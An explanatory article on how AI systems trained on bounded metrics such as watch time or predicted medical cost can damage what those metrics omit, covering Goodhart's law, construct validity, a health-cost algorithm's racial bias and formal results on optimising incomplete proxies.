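# Bounded metrics in AI systems: how to state their scope, and why they come to be read as measures of overall welfare

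## Metrics, proxies and overall welfare

A metric is a number computed from observations by a fixed rule, such as minutes watched, an average star rating or the medical costs of a group of patients. Developers train most current AI systems by adjusting them to improve some metric, which usually captures only part of what people care about. Such a metric is bounded, meaning that it measures one thing, for certain people in a certain setting, and is little guide to how well anyone's life goes overall. People often read it more broadly because a rising number is easy to mistake for a general improvement.

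### How developers train a system on a number

One example is a video recommender, the software that decides which clip a person sees next. Short-video apps start the next clip without waiting for a click, so clicks reveal little about interest. *Beyond a Scalar* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that watch time has therefore become the main feedback on these platforms. The apps log it for nearly every clip they show.

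Suppose a company wants its recommender to predict how long a person will watch a video. Each record in its logs contains facts about the viewer and the video, including the video's length, and the number of seconds the person watched. Developers run the model on a record, compare its prediction with the logged watch time, and slightly adjust the model's many parameters, which are numbers, to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the predictions are good enough for the app to rank the available videos by predicted watch time. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) describes a two-stage system in which one model picked candidates from the whole catalogue and another ranked them by expected watch time instead of the chance of a click.

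Developers can also train the choice of video directly, through reinforcement learning. The system observes a state, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule for choosing actions in each state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a YouTube recommender in these terms. The state is a summary of the person's watch history, an action is one video from a catalogue of about a million, and the policy gives every video a probability of selection. Training increases the probability of selecting videos that earned more reward. Observing a reward requires showing a video to a real person, so the policy had to learn from logs. It was also only one of several components in the recommender that nominated videos.

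The objective is the metric, or combination of metrics, that developers train or instruct a system to raise, and optimisation is the process of raising it. If the reward is minutes watched, a video that someone watches for twenty minutes receives ten times the reward of one that answers their question in two. Optimisation doesn't correct for this unless a developer builds in a correction.

### Metric, target and proxy

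The target is the thing people want a metric to stand for. A proxy is a metric that they use in place of a target they cannot measure directly or in full. In a 2012 post, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube told video makers that its suggestions had until then favoured videos that attracted clicks, and that it now favoured videos that lengthened the whole viewing session. More watching, the company wrote, was a signal that viewers were "happier with the content they've found". Here minutes are the metric, the viewer's happiness with the content is the target, and the company was using the first as a proxy for the second. (It had other reasons to want minutes, and the post mentions revenue.)

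Even a count of seconds watched needs interpretation. Liu and colleagues point out that ten seconds is nearly all of a 12-second video but an early exit from a 60-second one. Dividing by the video's length removes that ambiguity, but it does not help when the logged watch time exceeds the video's length, because the logs they used do not record whether the viewer replayed the video deliberately or the app looped it automatically.

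The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, distinguishes three ways in which a proxy can differ from what people value.

A subset proxy measures some of the attributes that matter to welfare and omits the others, which are called unmeasured attributes. Neth's example has two attributes, happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*), and the true value of a situation is *x* + *y*. Limited resources keep 2ˣ + 2ʸ at or below 20, and neither attribute can fall below zero. The best possible situation has about 3.32 of each, for a total of about 6.64. Someone who can measure only happiness will raise it to its maximum, about 4.25, which reduces beauty, the unmeasured attribute, to zero. The total then falls from 6 to about 4.25 if both attributes started at 3, but rises slightly, from 4 to about 4.25, if both started at 2. So optimizing a subset proxy does not always do harm, and the result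 depends heavily on the starting point. Theorems on omitted attributes give more general conditions.

A wrongly weighted proxy includes the right attributes but trades them off badly. Neth's example is a person who does not know how much *x* and *y* matter relative to each other and simply adds them. A recommender that gave equal credit for enjoyment and learning, regardless of the viewer or subject, would have this fault. The fault is easy to miss because a check for missing attributes would not find it. The signals used in a proxy raise a similar difficulty. YouTube's later account, *On YouTube's recommendation system*, says that some people share every video they watch, including those they rate at one or two stars, and that the system gives their shares less weight.

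A correlated proxy measures something that tends to move with the target but is not the target. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) recounts a case from medicine. Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked for the entries in patients' records that best predicted a later stroke. These included accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies, none of which makes sense as a risk factor. The records captured strokes through billing codes, and a code appears only if a person can get to a doctor, chooses to go and receives the right tests, so the model was largely picking out people who use a lot of health care.

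Minutes watched can have more than one of these faults. They only correlate with enjoyment, because a viewer may stay either because the video is good or because she is waiting for a payoff that never arrives. Todd Beaupré, a senior director at YouTube, raised the second possibility in a September 2026 interview reported by the trade publication PPC Land. Even a perfect measure of enjoyment would cover only part of what matters to the viewer.

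Companies respond by replacing the proxy, as YouTube's account of its own changes shows. Because clicks included videos that people opened and then abandoned, the company added watch time in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20%. People still regretted some of what they watched, so YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos and counted only time spent on those with four or five stars. Most people do not answer such surveys, so YouTube trained a model to predict the answers they would have given. The company checks these predictions against real answers kept out of the training. Because some viewers are very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, YouTube also brought in human evaluators to judge the quality of news and information. Each step dealt with a real defect, but a predicted survey answer is still a proxy for a real one, which is itself a proxy for what the viewer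 got out of the video. Beaupré's summary in 2026 was that no metric alone is a good indicator of value.

### What overall welfare could mean

Overall welfare means how well the lives of all those affected go, all things considered. Training on it directly would be simpler if there were an agreed number for it. To produce one, people would have to agree on what makes a single life go well and how to combine many lives, and they dispute both.

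The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines well-being as what is ultimately good for a person, rather than useful as a means, like money. Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three families. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being*, which argues against this sorting, quotes the standard version from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). On hedonistic theories, the best thing for someone is whatever makes her life happiest. On desire-fulfilment theories, it is whatever best fulfils her desires throughout her life. On objective list theories, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them, and the lists often include knowledge.

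**Example – one evening, three assessments**

A woman spends an evening watching flat-earth videos and gives each of them five stars. She enjoyed herself, so a hedonist would say the evening was good for her. She had also meant to study Spanish, which she cares about more, so on a desire theory the evening may have made her worse off. On an objective list theory that includes knowledge, she is worse off for believing what she saw. Collecting better data would not settle which assessment is right, because the theories disagree about what should be measured.

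Adding up different people's welfare is also difficult. Economists describe a person's preferences with a utility function, which gives higher numbers to outcomes she prefers. These numbers have no natural unit. As Neth notes, if *u* describes her preferences, then so does *au* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*. Suppose a change to a video feed raises Ann's utility by 2 and lowers Ben's by 1, so the total rises by 1. If we multiply Ben's scale by 3, it describes his preferences just as well, but the same change now lowers his utility by 3 and the total falls by 1. To judge whether the change was an improvement, we need a way to compare Ann's utility with Ben's, and we can't get one from their preferences alone.

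The economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that nobody can find this exchange rate between people's welfare by observation, since introspection gives no one access to another person's mind. Many economists agree, yet people make such comparisons constantly. If a host leaves a dish off the menu because one guest finds it revolting, though another quite likes it, she has compared their welfare, and most of us would think she judged correctly. Binmore (2009) remarks in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* that there are at least as many views on how to compare people's welfare as there are authors on the subject. Even if the exchange rate were settled, we would still have to choose a rule, such as maximizing total welfare or securing the best outcome for whoever is worst off.

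Assessing a recommender's effect on overall welfare means considering many groups. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, name users, content creators, platforms and non-users. They drew up a list of relevant values with the help of about 40 members of a non-profit partnership on AI, and found tensions throughout it. For example, one person's free expression can make others feel unsafe, and entertaining content may benefit a user less over the years than informative content. They also reasonably ask critics of engagement metrics what a recommender should optimise for instead. A developer has to choose some objective, and any objective she can specify will be narrower than welfare.

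### Goodhart's law

The best-known warning about proxies is Goodhart's law: once people turn a measure into a target, it stops measuring well. Here "target" means the number people are trying to raise, not the thing they ultimately want. The law's popular wording, paraphrased here, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997. The idea goes back to a 1975 article on monetary policy by the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s, as Thomas and Uminsky recount, central banks in several countries looked for monetary quantities with a stable relationship to inflation and tried to control inflation through them. In most cases the relationship broke down once the banks did so.

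*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) begins with an older case. In 1902 the French authorities in Hanoi, fearing plague, paid a bounty for dead rats and later for their tails alone. Residents handed in thousands of tails. Soon people noticed live rats without tails, which the catchers may have spared so that they would breed. Some residents were also farming rats for the bounty.

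The rat farmers acted deliberately, but John and colleagues argue that intent is unnecessary. Selection on an imperfect proxy is enough, because it keeps whatever scores well, regardless of why. The law therefore matters for machine learning, which works by selection. Thomas and Uminsky even say that deep learning is by definition a process in which a measure is the target. The plain form of the law is too strong, though. John and colleagues describe a pressure that makes the proxy diverge from the goal, often only partly, and that other forces in the system can limit.

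### Damage by the system and overreading by people

A bounded metric can lead to two different failures. The system may damage something the metric omits, or people may read more into the metric than it can support. Discussions of Goodhart's law often conflate the two.

Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, has alleged damage of this kind at the company. Thomas and Uminsky report his claim that optimising for watch time favoured conspiracy theories, because viewers who came to believe that all other media were lying kept watching. YouTube disputes the premise, saying that it has no evidence that such borderline material is more engaging on average, and that watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months when it demoted tabloid-style content. That figure is the company's own, and tabloid content is not quite what Chaslot was describing. *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*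 (Carvalho, 2022) trained recommenders in a simulated toy society to keep users coming back. They generally left the society worse off than recommenders with better-aligned rewards did. Such a simulation can show that damage is possible, but it provides little evidence of how much a real platform causes.

Readers overread a bounded metric when they move from a result on that metric to a claim about overall welfare, a move called drift. In a small instance from 2012, YouTube went from more minutes watched to happier viewers without measuring happiness. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, is more restrained. It grants that higher retention "should reflect greater consumer welfare" but confines its own model to what people choose.

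Either failure can occur without the other. An engineer may know that minutes are not welfare and still release a system that makes people lose sleep. And people can overread a statistic that no machine optimises, as many have done with gross domestic product. But overreading also leads to damage, because managers who take a number for welfare will want to raise it everywhere. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube used its corporate metrics to guide most business and technical decisions, including how it paid staff and built its recommender.

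One proposed safeguard is to write a scope statement before any results come in. It specifies the target, people, setting and range of optimisation for which the metric has been shown to be informative, and what readers should not infer from it. YouTube set a similar limit years after rebuilding its recommendations around watch time. In a later account, the company said that clicks, watch time and surveys work well for music and entertainment, but that news and scientific subjects need a separate judgement of quality.

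It is unclear whether an earlier statement would have prevented either failure. A statement does not change the objective, so it can reduce damage only if someone acts on it, for example by keeping the system away from news or stopping the optimisation sooner. It could prevent overreading more directly, if readers still remember the caveat when the number goes up.

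## Settling what the metric measures and where it holds

The writer of a scope statement has to find out what the metric measures before telling readers what they may infer from it. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, borrow a method for this from the social sciences, where researchers often study constructs, which are things they cannot observe, such as intelligence or political ideology. Health and learning are also constructs, and anyone who measures them makes assumptions that need to be stated and tested before the numbers are used.

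### A procedure in four steps

A developer can apply the method to a metric as follows:

1. Name the target precisely enough that other people could disagree with the choice. "Health" is too loose, but a reviewer can check "the number of chronic conditions that flare up next year" against medical records.
2. Write down the assumptions that connect the metric to the target, including those that seem too obvious to mention.
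3. Test the assumptions, preferably against data that played no part in building the metric.
4. Record the people, setting and period for which the assumptions held, and note which assumptions nobody has tested.

Stating what a metric is meant to measure can reveal what a dispute is about. The US justice system uses a score called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Critics showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Its maker replied that a high score implied the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Each side was right by its own definition of fairness, and several papers have since proved that a score like COMPAS can't satisfy both definitions when the two groups reoffend at different rates. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the parties disagreed about values, and that the mathematics hid this from the people most affected.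 They require only that the developer say which meaning she has chosen, not that everyone agree on a target before measurement starts.

Even obvious assumptions belong on the list, because they can do a lot of damage when they are wrong. Britain's Universal Credit system adjusts benefits to a claimant's monthly income, which it calculated by adding up the wages she received in each one-month window, counted from the date of her claim. This works only if each window contains one month's pay. According to a Human Rights Watch report cited by Jacobs and Wallach, a person who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and so receive too little benefit. Moving the start of the window by a few days and recalculating the income would have exposed the problem.

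The record in step 4 needs a date because the link between metric and target can change. *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* (Diaz and Madaio, 2024) describes a metric as an approximation of quality for a particular population doing a particular task. Many media platforms treat the time people spend on an item as a sign of its relevance to them, but faster connections and devices can alter that relationship even if what people find relevant stays the same. The task matters too, since a tool that suggests the next word may help someone write a text message but be of little use for a scientific paper.

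### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement supports claims about the thing people take it to measure. Jacobs and Wallach stress that it is a matter of degree and must be established by argument, not with a checklist. They divide it into seven aspects, of which content, convergent, predictive and consequential validity matter most for stating a metric's scope. Teacher ratings illustrate most of these. Many American school districts rate teachers with "value-added" models, which use changes in pupils' test scores as a proxy for the teacher's effectiveness.

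A preliminary check is whether the metric is reliable, meaning that it gives similar results for similar inputs. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with over 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching can hardly have changed that much, so the score probably reflected something else.

A metric has content validity if it covers everything relevant to the target and nothing irrelevant. Test scores, as a measure of teaching, omit whatever good teachers do that tests don't capture. One widely used model also treats each pupil's score as roughly an average plus the effects of present and past teachers, which leaves out the rest of the child's life. A developer can examine content validity by reading the formula, before she has any data.

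Testing convergent validity means comparing the metric with other measures of the same target. Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, received a low value-added score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents. Such a disagreement doesn't prove which measure is wrong, but it needs an explanation. Agreement can also mislead. COMPAS counts arrests as reoffending, so it would probably agree with other scores that do the same, but all of them would miss crimes that led to no arrest.

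The comparison is more informative alongside a check for discriminant validity, which tests whether the metric also tracks things it shouldn't. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies both checks to tests of mathematical reasoning for AI models. If several such tests measure the same ability, their scores should correlate, and the pattern of correlations should also separate that ability from others.

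A metric has predictive validity if it predicts facts that are related to the target but did not go into the metric. Machine-learning developers routinely test models on data held back from training, and may mistake this for a check of predictive validity. The test measures only how well a model predicts the number it was trained to predict. If that number is a poor proxy for the target, an accurate model will reproduce the fault.

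Consequential validity covers what happens when people use the measurements. Districts used value-added scores to decide which teachers kept their jobs, and the scores encouraged teachers to teach to the test. Such effects make it hard to separate the question of whether to use a metric from the question of what it measures, because once teachers drill pupils for the test, a given score no longer means what it did before.

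### What a review of AI benchmarks found

Developers compare language models, the systems behind chatbots, on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how well benchmark creators had established construct validity. The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, the latest from 2024, and used keywords, automated screening and human judgement to select 445 that introduced a benchmark. Twenty-nine experts then recorded what each benchmark's creators meant to measure, which tasks they used, how they scored them and what evidence they gave.

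Most papers (78.2%) defined the ability they were testing, although 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just over half (53.4%) offered evidence of construct validity, but that includes some papers that only suggested their design captured users' intentions better, so the figure is not an estimate of how many benchmarks are valid.

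The choice of questions can unintentionally narrow a benchmark's scope. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses problems from AIME, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

The reviewers also examine GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school math problems, and judge it generally valid for measuring performance on such problems. But models do markedly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because their training data included the originals. The reviewers ask for greater clarity when results on "math problems" are interpreted as evidence of "logical reasoning". They also recommend stating which parts of an ability a benchmark covers and which it excludes, in effect a small scope statement.

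The review left out benchmarks companies released without peer review, and two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But its general finding is still largely current. In August 2026, *Measurement Without Validity* still described the attention AI evaluators pay to construct validity as limited.

### A worked case: predicting cost in place of need

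Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so they use algorithms to decide which patients to consider. In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the largest of these algorithms in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They had access to its inputs, predictions and label (the outcome it was trained to predict), which is unusual for outside researchers.

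The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not her race, to predict her total medical costs in the next. The health system used this prediction as a risk score. It automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. Two assumptions connected the score to the programme's purpose: that the patients who would cost the most were those who needed the most care, and that the patients who needed the most care would benefit most from the programme.

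To test the link between cost and need, Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and White patients with the same score, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so anyone who checked the algorithm only against its label, cost, would have found little racial bias. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients with the same score also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

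The explanation is that Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but poorer patients may lack transport or be unable to leave work, and the researchers also point to discrimination and to Black patients' lower trust in the health system. A model that predicts cost correctly will therefore tend to rank a Black patient below an equally ill White patient.

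The researchers estimated the effect on the programme in two ways, and the results differ considerably. One estimate came from a simulation in which they replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used health records from the year the algorithm was predicting, which no hospital would have had in advance.

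They also trained new models on different labels and tested them on patients left out of training. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. This second comparison is the better guide to what a developer could have achieved by changing only the label.

The change made the algorithm less useful to a hospital that mainly wanted to find expensive patients. The highest-risk group accounted for 16.5% of all costs under the cost label and 12.1% under the chronic-conditions label. Wanting to find these patients was understandable, since the programme existed partly to reduce costs and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted them. But accuracy in predicting costs does not by itself justify using the prediction as a measure of need.

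Human review did not make up for the label. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The share of Black patients was 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores, and 26.9% in one that picked the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band.

These figures describe one health system more than ten years ago, so a hospital considering a current product would need to ask what label the product uses and repeat the comparison on its own patients. A record of the original test might read as follows.

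**Example – recording the scope of the cost model**

- Metric: predicted medical costs in the following year.
- Target: need for extra care, judged by active chronic conditions.
- Held: patients with equal scores had roughly equal costs, whether Black or White.
- Failed: patients with equal scores were not equally ill.
- People and setting: Black and White primary care patients in one American health system, 2013 to 2015.
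- Not tested: whether the patients with the greatest need gain most from the programme.

### Why a correlation is not enough

The last entry matters because need and benefit are different quantities. Suppose the programme would cut Carla's risk of an emergency admission from 80% to 75%, and David's from 40% to 15%. Carla has the greater need, but David would benefit five times as much. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that finding the patients who benefit most means estimating the programme's effect on each of them. Health systems avoid this difficult problem by assuming that the patients with the greatest need will benefit most.

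A similar problem arises whenever a system raises a metric. Past data may show that the metric and the target moved together, but not how the target will change when someone raises the metric. Medical costs rise with illness because sick people receive more treatment, but charging a patient more would raise the metric without changing how ill she is.

**Example – minutes on a study app**

Keen pupils use an app for 60 minutes a week and average 80 in the exam. Other pupils use it for 20 minutes and average 60. A line through these figures gives half a mark for every extra minute. The developer then trains the app to increase minutes, and it learns to send reminders to keep up a daily streak. Soon the other pupils also spend 60 minutes a week, so the line predicts that they will average 80. But the original data fit equally well with their average staying at 60, which will happen if keenness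 produced both the minutes and the marks and these pupils open the app only to protect their streaks.

The developer could find out by switching on the reminders for a randomly chosen half of the pupils and comparing exam marks as well as minutes. Random assignment should make keenness about the same in both halves. The result would apply to reminders, not to minutes in general. Better lessons might also keep pupils on the app for 60 minutes, and those minutes could well raise their marks. The effect of raising the metric depends on how it is raised, so the record should include which change the developer tested and over what range. A benefit between 20 and 60 minutes is weak evidence of a benefit at 200, where there may be overoptimisation (raising a proxy so far that the target starts to fall).

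Experiments are harder when the target takes years to appear. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) summarises a talk by the economist Susan Athey on this problem. Researchers who want to know how an education programme affects earnings can't wait ten years for each answer, so they value short-term measures that predict later outcomes. Athey also warned that improving a short-term measure can work directly against the long-term goal. Test scores might predict earnings well among past pupils and still be a bad guide to a programme that drills pupils for the test. To rule this out, researchers would have to follow some programmes long enough to see whether those that raised scores also raised earnings.

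### When the name is wider than the metric

Even a developer who has done all this can undo it by naming the metric after its target. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *The AI Economist*, built a simulated economy in which software agents gather wood and stone, trade and build houses for coin. Another AI system, the planner, sets their income tax rates. The researchers trained the planner to raise a number that they called social welfare, which is equality multiplied by productivity:

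equality = 1 − Gini × *N*/(*N* − 1)

social welfare = equality × total coin

Here *N* is the number of agents. The Gini index is a standard measure of inequality that is zero when every agent has the same amount. The factor *N*/(*N* − 1) makes equality exactly zero when one agent has everything. Two economies of three agents illustrate the formula.

| | Coin held by each person | Total coin | Gini | Equality | "Social welfare" |
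|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy A | 10, 20, 30 | 60 | 0.222 | 0.667 | 40 |
| Economy B | 10, 20, 90 | 120 | 0.444 | 0.333 | 40 |

Economy B has twice as much coin but the same score, because all of the extra belongs to the richest person. With three people, the formula simplifies to twice the poorest person's coin plus the middle person's coin, so the richest person's coin drops out whatever the amounts are. In an economy of *N* people, the *k*th poorest person's coin has a weight of 2(*N* − *k*)/(*N* − 1), which runs from 2 for the poorest to 0 for the richest. This weighting is one answer to the disputed question of how to combine many lives, and readers can't tell from the term "social welfare" which answer it is.

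The score also omits a good deal that matters to the people in an economy:

- how long and how hard they worked for their coin
- their health, safety and friendships
- differences in what they need, so that an ill person and a healthy one with the same coin count alike
- whether any wood and stone remain for later.

In economics, "social welfare function" is a technical term for whatever a planner sets out to maximise, so a specialist would not take the phrase for a complete account of welfare, but other readers might. A later paper with the same short title, *The AI Economist* (2021), reports that the system "achieves the highest social welfare throughout". It tests more than one social welfare objective, including a utilitarian one, and the size of the improvement depends on which is used. In one setting with ten agents, the system improved on the Saez tax, an established method from tax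 theory, by about 2% on the utilitarian objective and 8.6% on equality times productivity.

*Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), a companion paper, warns that the simulation does not capture many aspects of the real world. It also does not endorse the simulation's tax policies for actual use. These caveats concern the simulation, but even a perfectly realistic one would produce a score that ignored everything on the list above. The abstract of the 2020 paper describes the result more exactly, because it states what the planner improved: the trade-off between equality and productivity, by 16%.

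## Estimating the cost of what the metric leaves out

A reader can't tell from a list of unmeasured attributes how much harm to expect if a system neglects them. In the example with happiness and beauty, raising happiness alone did harm from one starting point and a little good from another. That example is a small case of the model that *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) uses to examine when optimising an incomplete proxy must eventually make things worse. The model shows which facts about a real system are needed to estimate the harm it will do, but it can't provide the estimate itself.

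### The model

A person wants to improve the world and has to work through a machine. The model has five parts:

- Attributes: numbers that describe the state of the world. The person cares about all of them and always prefers more of each.
- True utility: a function of all the attributes that gives higher values to states the person prefers.
- Resource constraint: a limit on total cost. Every attribute costs something, so past a certain point raising one means lowering another.
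- Lower bounds: a level for each attribute below which it cannot fall.
- Proxy utility: the function the machine maximises. It rises with each attribute it includes, but it includes only some of them.

In the model, the machine can move the world along any path through feasible states that ends with the proxy at its maximum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommender. Its designers care about advertising revenue (*A*), the quality of people's engagement (*B*), the diversity of the content (*C*) and the well-being of the community (*D*). True utility is *A* + *B* + *C* + *D*. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so *A*² + *B*² + *C*² + *D*² cannot exceed 100. Because the terms are squared, each further increase in an attribute uses more of the 100. Raising it from 3 to 4 uses 7, and raising it from 6 to 7 uses 13. Revenue is easy to measure and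 community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers settle on *A* + *B* as the proxy.

True utility in this model is whatever the designers want, including revenue. Before it could represent overall welfare, someone would have to decide how to compare and combine the welfare of different people. Neth, who discusses the same model, notes that the model assumes this problem away.

### Unmeasured attributes fall to their lower bounds

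The first theorem states that if the optimisation settles on a state, every unmeasured attribute is at its lower bound there. For the proof, suppose the recommender has settled on a state in which diversity is above its lower bound. Reducing diversity slightly doesn't change the proxy, which does not include diversity, but it frees some of the budget. Using that budget to increase revenue raises the proxy. The original state therefore did not have the highest possible proxy, and the recommender would not have settled on it. The argument works for any unmeasured attribute and any optimisation method.

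Individual trades can look harmless. When all four attributes are at 5 and the budget is fully used, cutting diversity by 0.1 lets revenue rise by about 0.098, so true utility hardly changes. Once *C* and *D* have fallen to 1 and *A* and *B* have risen to 7, the same cut raises revenue by only about 0.014. The recommender still makes the trade because the proxy rises.

Suppose *A* and *B* are each 3 and *C* and *D* are each 6 before optimisation. This state uses 90 of the 100 units and has a true utility of 18. The table follows a recommender that uses up the spare budget and then trades away diversity and well-being in equal amounts.

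| *C* and *D*, each | *A* and *B*, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (start) | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| 6 (budget used up) | 3.74 | 7.48 | 19.48 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 4 | 5.83 | 11.66 | 19.66 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 12.81 | 18.81 |
| 2 | 6.78 | 13.56 | 17.56 |
| 1 | 7 | 14 | 16 |
| 0 | 7.07 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

True utility peaks at 20 and drops below its starting value once *C* and *D* are under about 2.3. If *C* and *D* have a lower bound of 0, true utility ends near 14.1. A manager who saw only the proxy column would see steady improvement. Because the example is symmetrical, choosing any other pair of attributes for the proxy would lead to the same final utility.

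Neth points out that the proof requires the proxy, but not true utility, to rise with the attributes the proxy includes. The theorem therefore also covers a proxy that is merely correlated with what people want, such as minutes on a study app, which have no value in themselves. It suggests that optimisation can remove this correlation by taking resources away from whatever the proxy omits, including what people wanted.

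### When the loss has no limit

Driving an attribute to its lower bound need not be bad, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge. Neth gives a case where it is right. Two attributes, *x* and *y*, can add up to at most 5, true utility is *x* + 2*y*, and the proxy is *y*. Each unit of *x* that the system gives up allows another unit of *y*, which adds twice as much utility, so the state with the highest proxy value is also the best one.

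Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives a condition that rules out such luck. For any level of true utility, the set of states that reach it within the resource constraint, ignoring the lower bounds, must be compact, which means that it is bounded in every direction and includes its own edge. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that either exceeds the resource constraint or has low true utility.

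If the condition holds, every incomplete proxy is dangerous in that optimising it will eventually bring true utility down to or below any given level, however low, provided at least one unmeasured attribute has a low enough lower bound. The theorem also includes the converse, that the condition holds if every incomplete proxy is dangerous in this sense.

The argument for the harmful direction extends the earlier proof. Among the feasible states that reach the chosen level of utility, compactness guarantees that one has the highest proxy. If the lower bound on an unmeasured attribute leaves room, the machine can reduce that attribute from there and use the freed resources to increase a measured one. The proxy then exceeds the highest value possible at the chosen level of utility, so the new state's true utility must be below that level. A machine that keeps raising the proxy will therefore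 push true utility below the chosen level.

The happiness and beauty example shows how large the loss can be. With a lower bound of 0 on beauty, happiness and the total both ended at about 4.25. If beauty could fall to −10, happiness would end at about 4.32 and the total at about −5.68. The system would give up ten units of beauty for 0.07 of happiness, and a still lower bound would make the total worse without limit. (The recommender example can't show this, because the square of a number grows again below zero, so pushing diversity below zero would use up budget.)

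Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also explain why trades between attributes can raise utility at first and lower it later. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the change in true utility from a small increase in the attribute, divided by the change in cost. In the recommender example, this is 1 divided by twice the attribute's value. At the start it is 1/6 for revenue and engagement quality and 1/12 for diversity and well-being, so a little budget moved from diversity to revenue adds twice as much utility as it did before. At 5 of each, all four sensitivities are 1/10. Beyond that point, any budget the recommender moves would add more utility if left where it was. Overoptimisation tends to occur when people value each further unit of an attribute less, or when each further unit costs more. A developer could check for both conditions without writing down a full utility function.

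The theorems depend heavily on their assumptions. In the reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) published by NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, one referee complained that the assumption that everything rises with every attribute is "doing a lot of work". Another objected that the model implies a machine able to perform arbitrary tasks, whereas developers build and test systems for specific tasks. This objection matters for an estimate because a recommender cannot trade away an attribute it has no influence over. The list of unmeasured attributes should therefore record which ones the system can affect.

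### Whether the harm will happen

Compactness does not show that optimising a particular proxy will do harm. Neth argues that the condition is too weak to establish this and, in another respect, too strong.

The compactness condition is too weak because the theorem only covers cases where the lower bounds are low enough. Suppose that something keeps the recommender's diversity and well-being from falling below 4. The optimisation then stops at the row of the table where both are 4, and true utility ends near 19.7, up from 18. Compactness holds whether the lower bound is 0 or 4, since the condition ignores lower bounds, but optimising the proxy reduces true utility when the bound is 0 and increases it when the bound is 4.

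The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function that is bounded below. If true utility can never fall below some level, the set of feasible states at or above that level includes every feasible state. That set is unbounded, so it isn't compact. Neth shows that a proxy can still do harm in such cases. He replaces the total, *x* + *y*, in the happiness and beauty example with 1/(1 + e⁻⁽ˣ⁺ʸ⁾), which always lies between 0 and 1. Starting from 3 of each, raising happiness alone lowers true utility from about 0.998 to about 0.986. The new function ranks all the states in the same order as the old one, so the proxy leads to the same bad choice even though the condition no longer holds.

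Neth offers two conditions instead. Minimal Balance holds if, in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one unmeasured attribute is above its lower bound. Optimising the proxy then cannot lead to the best state. Actual Balance, a stronger condition, holds if some unmeasured attribute is now above its lower bound and every feasible state where that attribute is at its bound is worse than the current one. Optimising the proxy then leads to a worse state than doing nothing.

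He also defines two measures of the damage. Ideal proxy loss is the true utility of the best feasible state minus that of the state where the proxy is highest. Actual proxy loss is the true utility of the starting state minus that of the state where the proxy is highest. The best state in the recommender example has 5 of each attribute and a utility of 20, which gives these results:

| | Lower bound of 0 on *C* and *D* | Lower bound of 4 on *C* and *D* |
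|---|---|---|
| Final true utility | 14.1 | 19.7 |
| Minimal Balance | holds | holds |
| Best utility with *C* at its lower bound | 17.3 | 19.9 |
| Actual Balance | holds | fails |
| Ideal proxy loss | 5.9 | 0.3 |
| Actual proxy loss | 3.9 | −1.7 |

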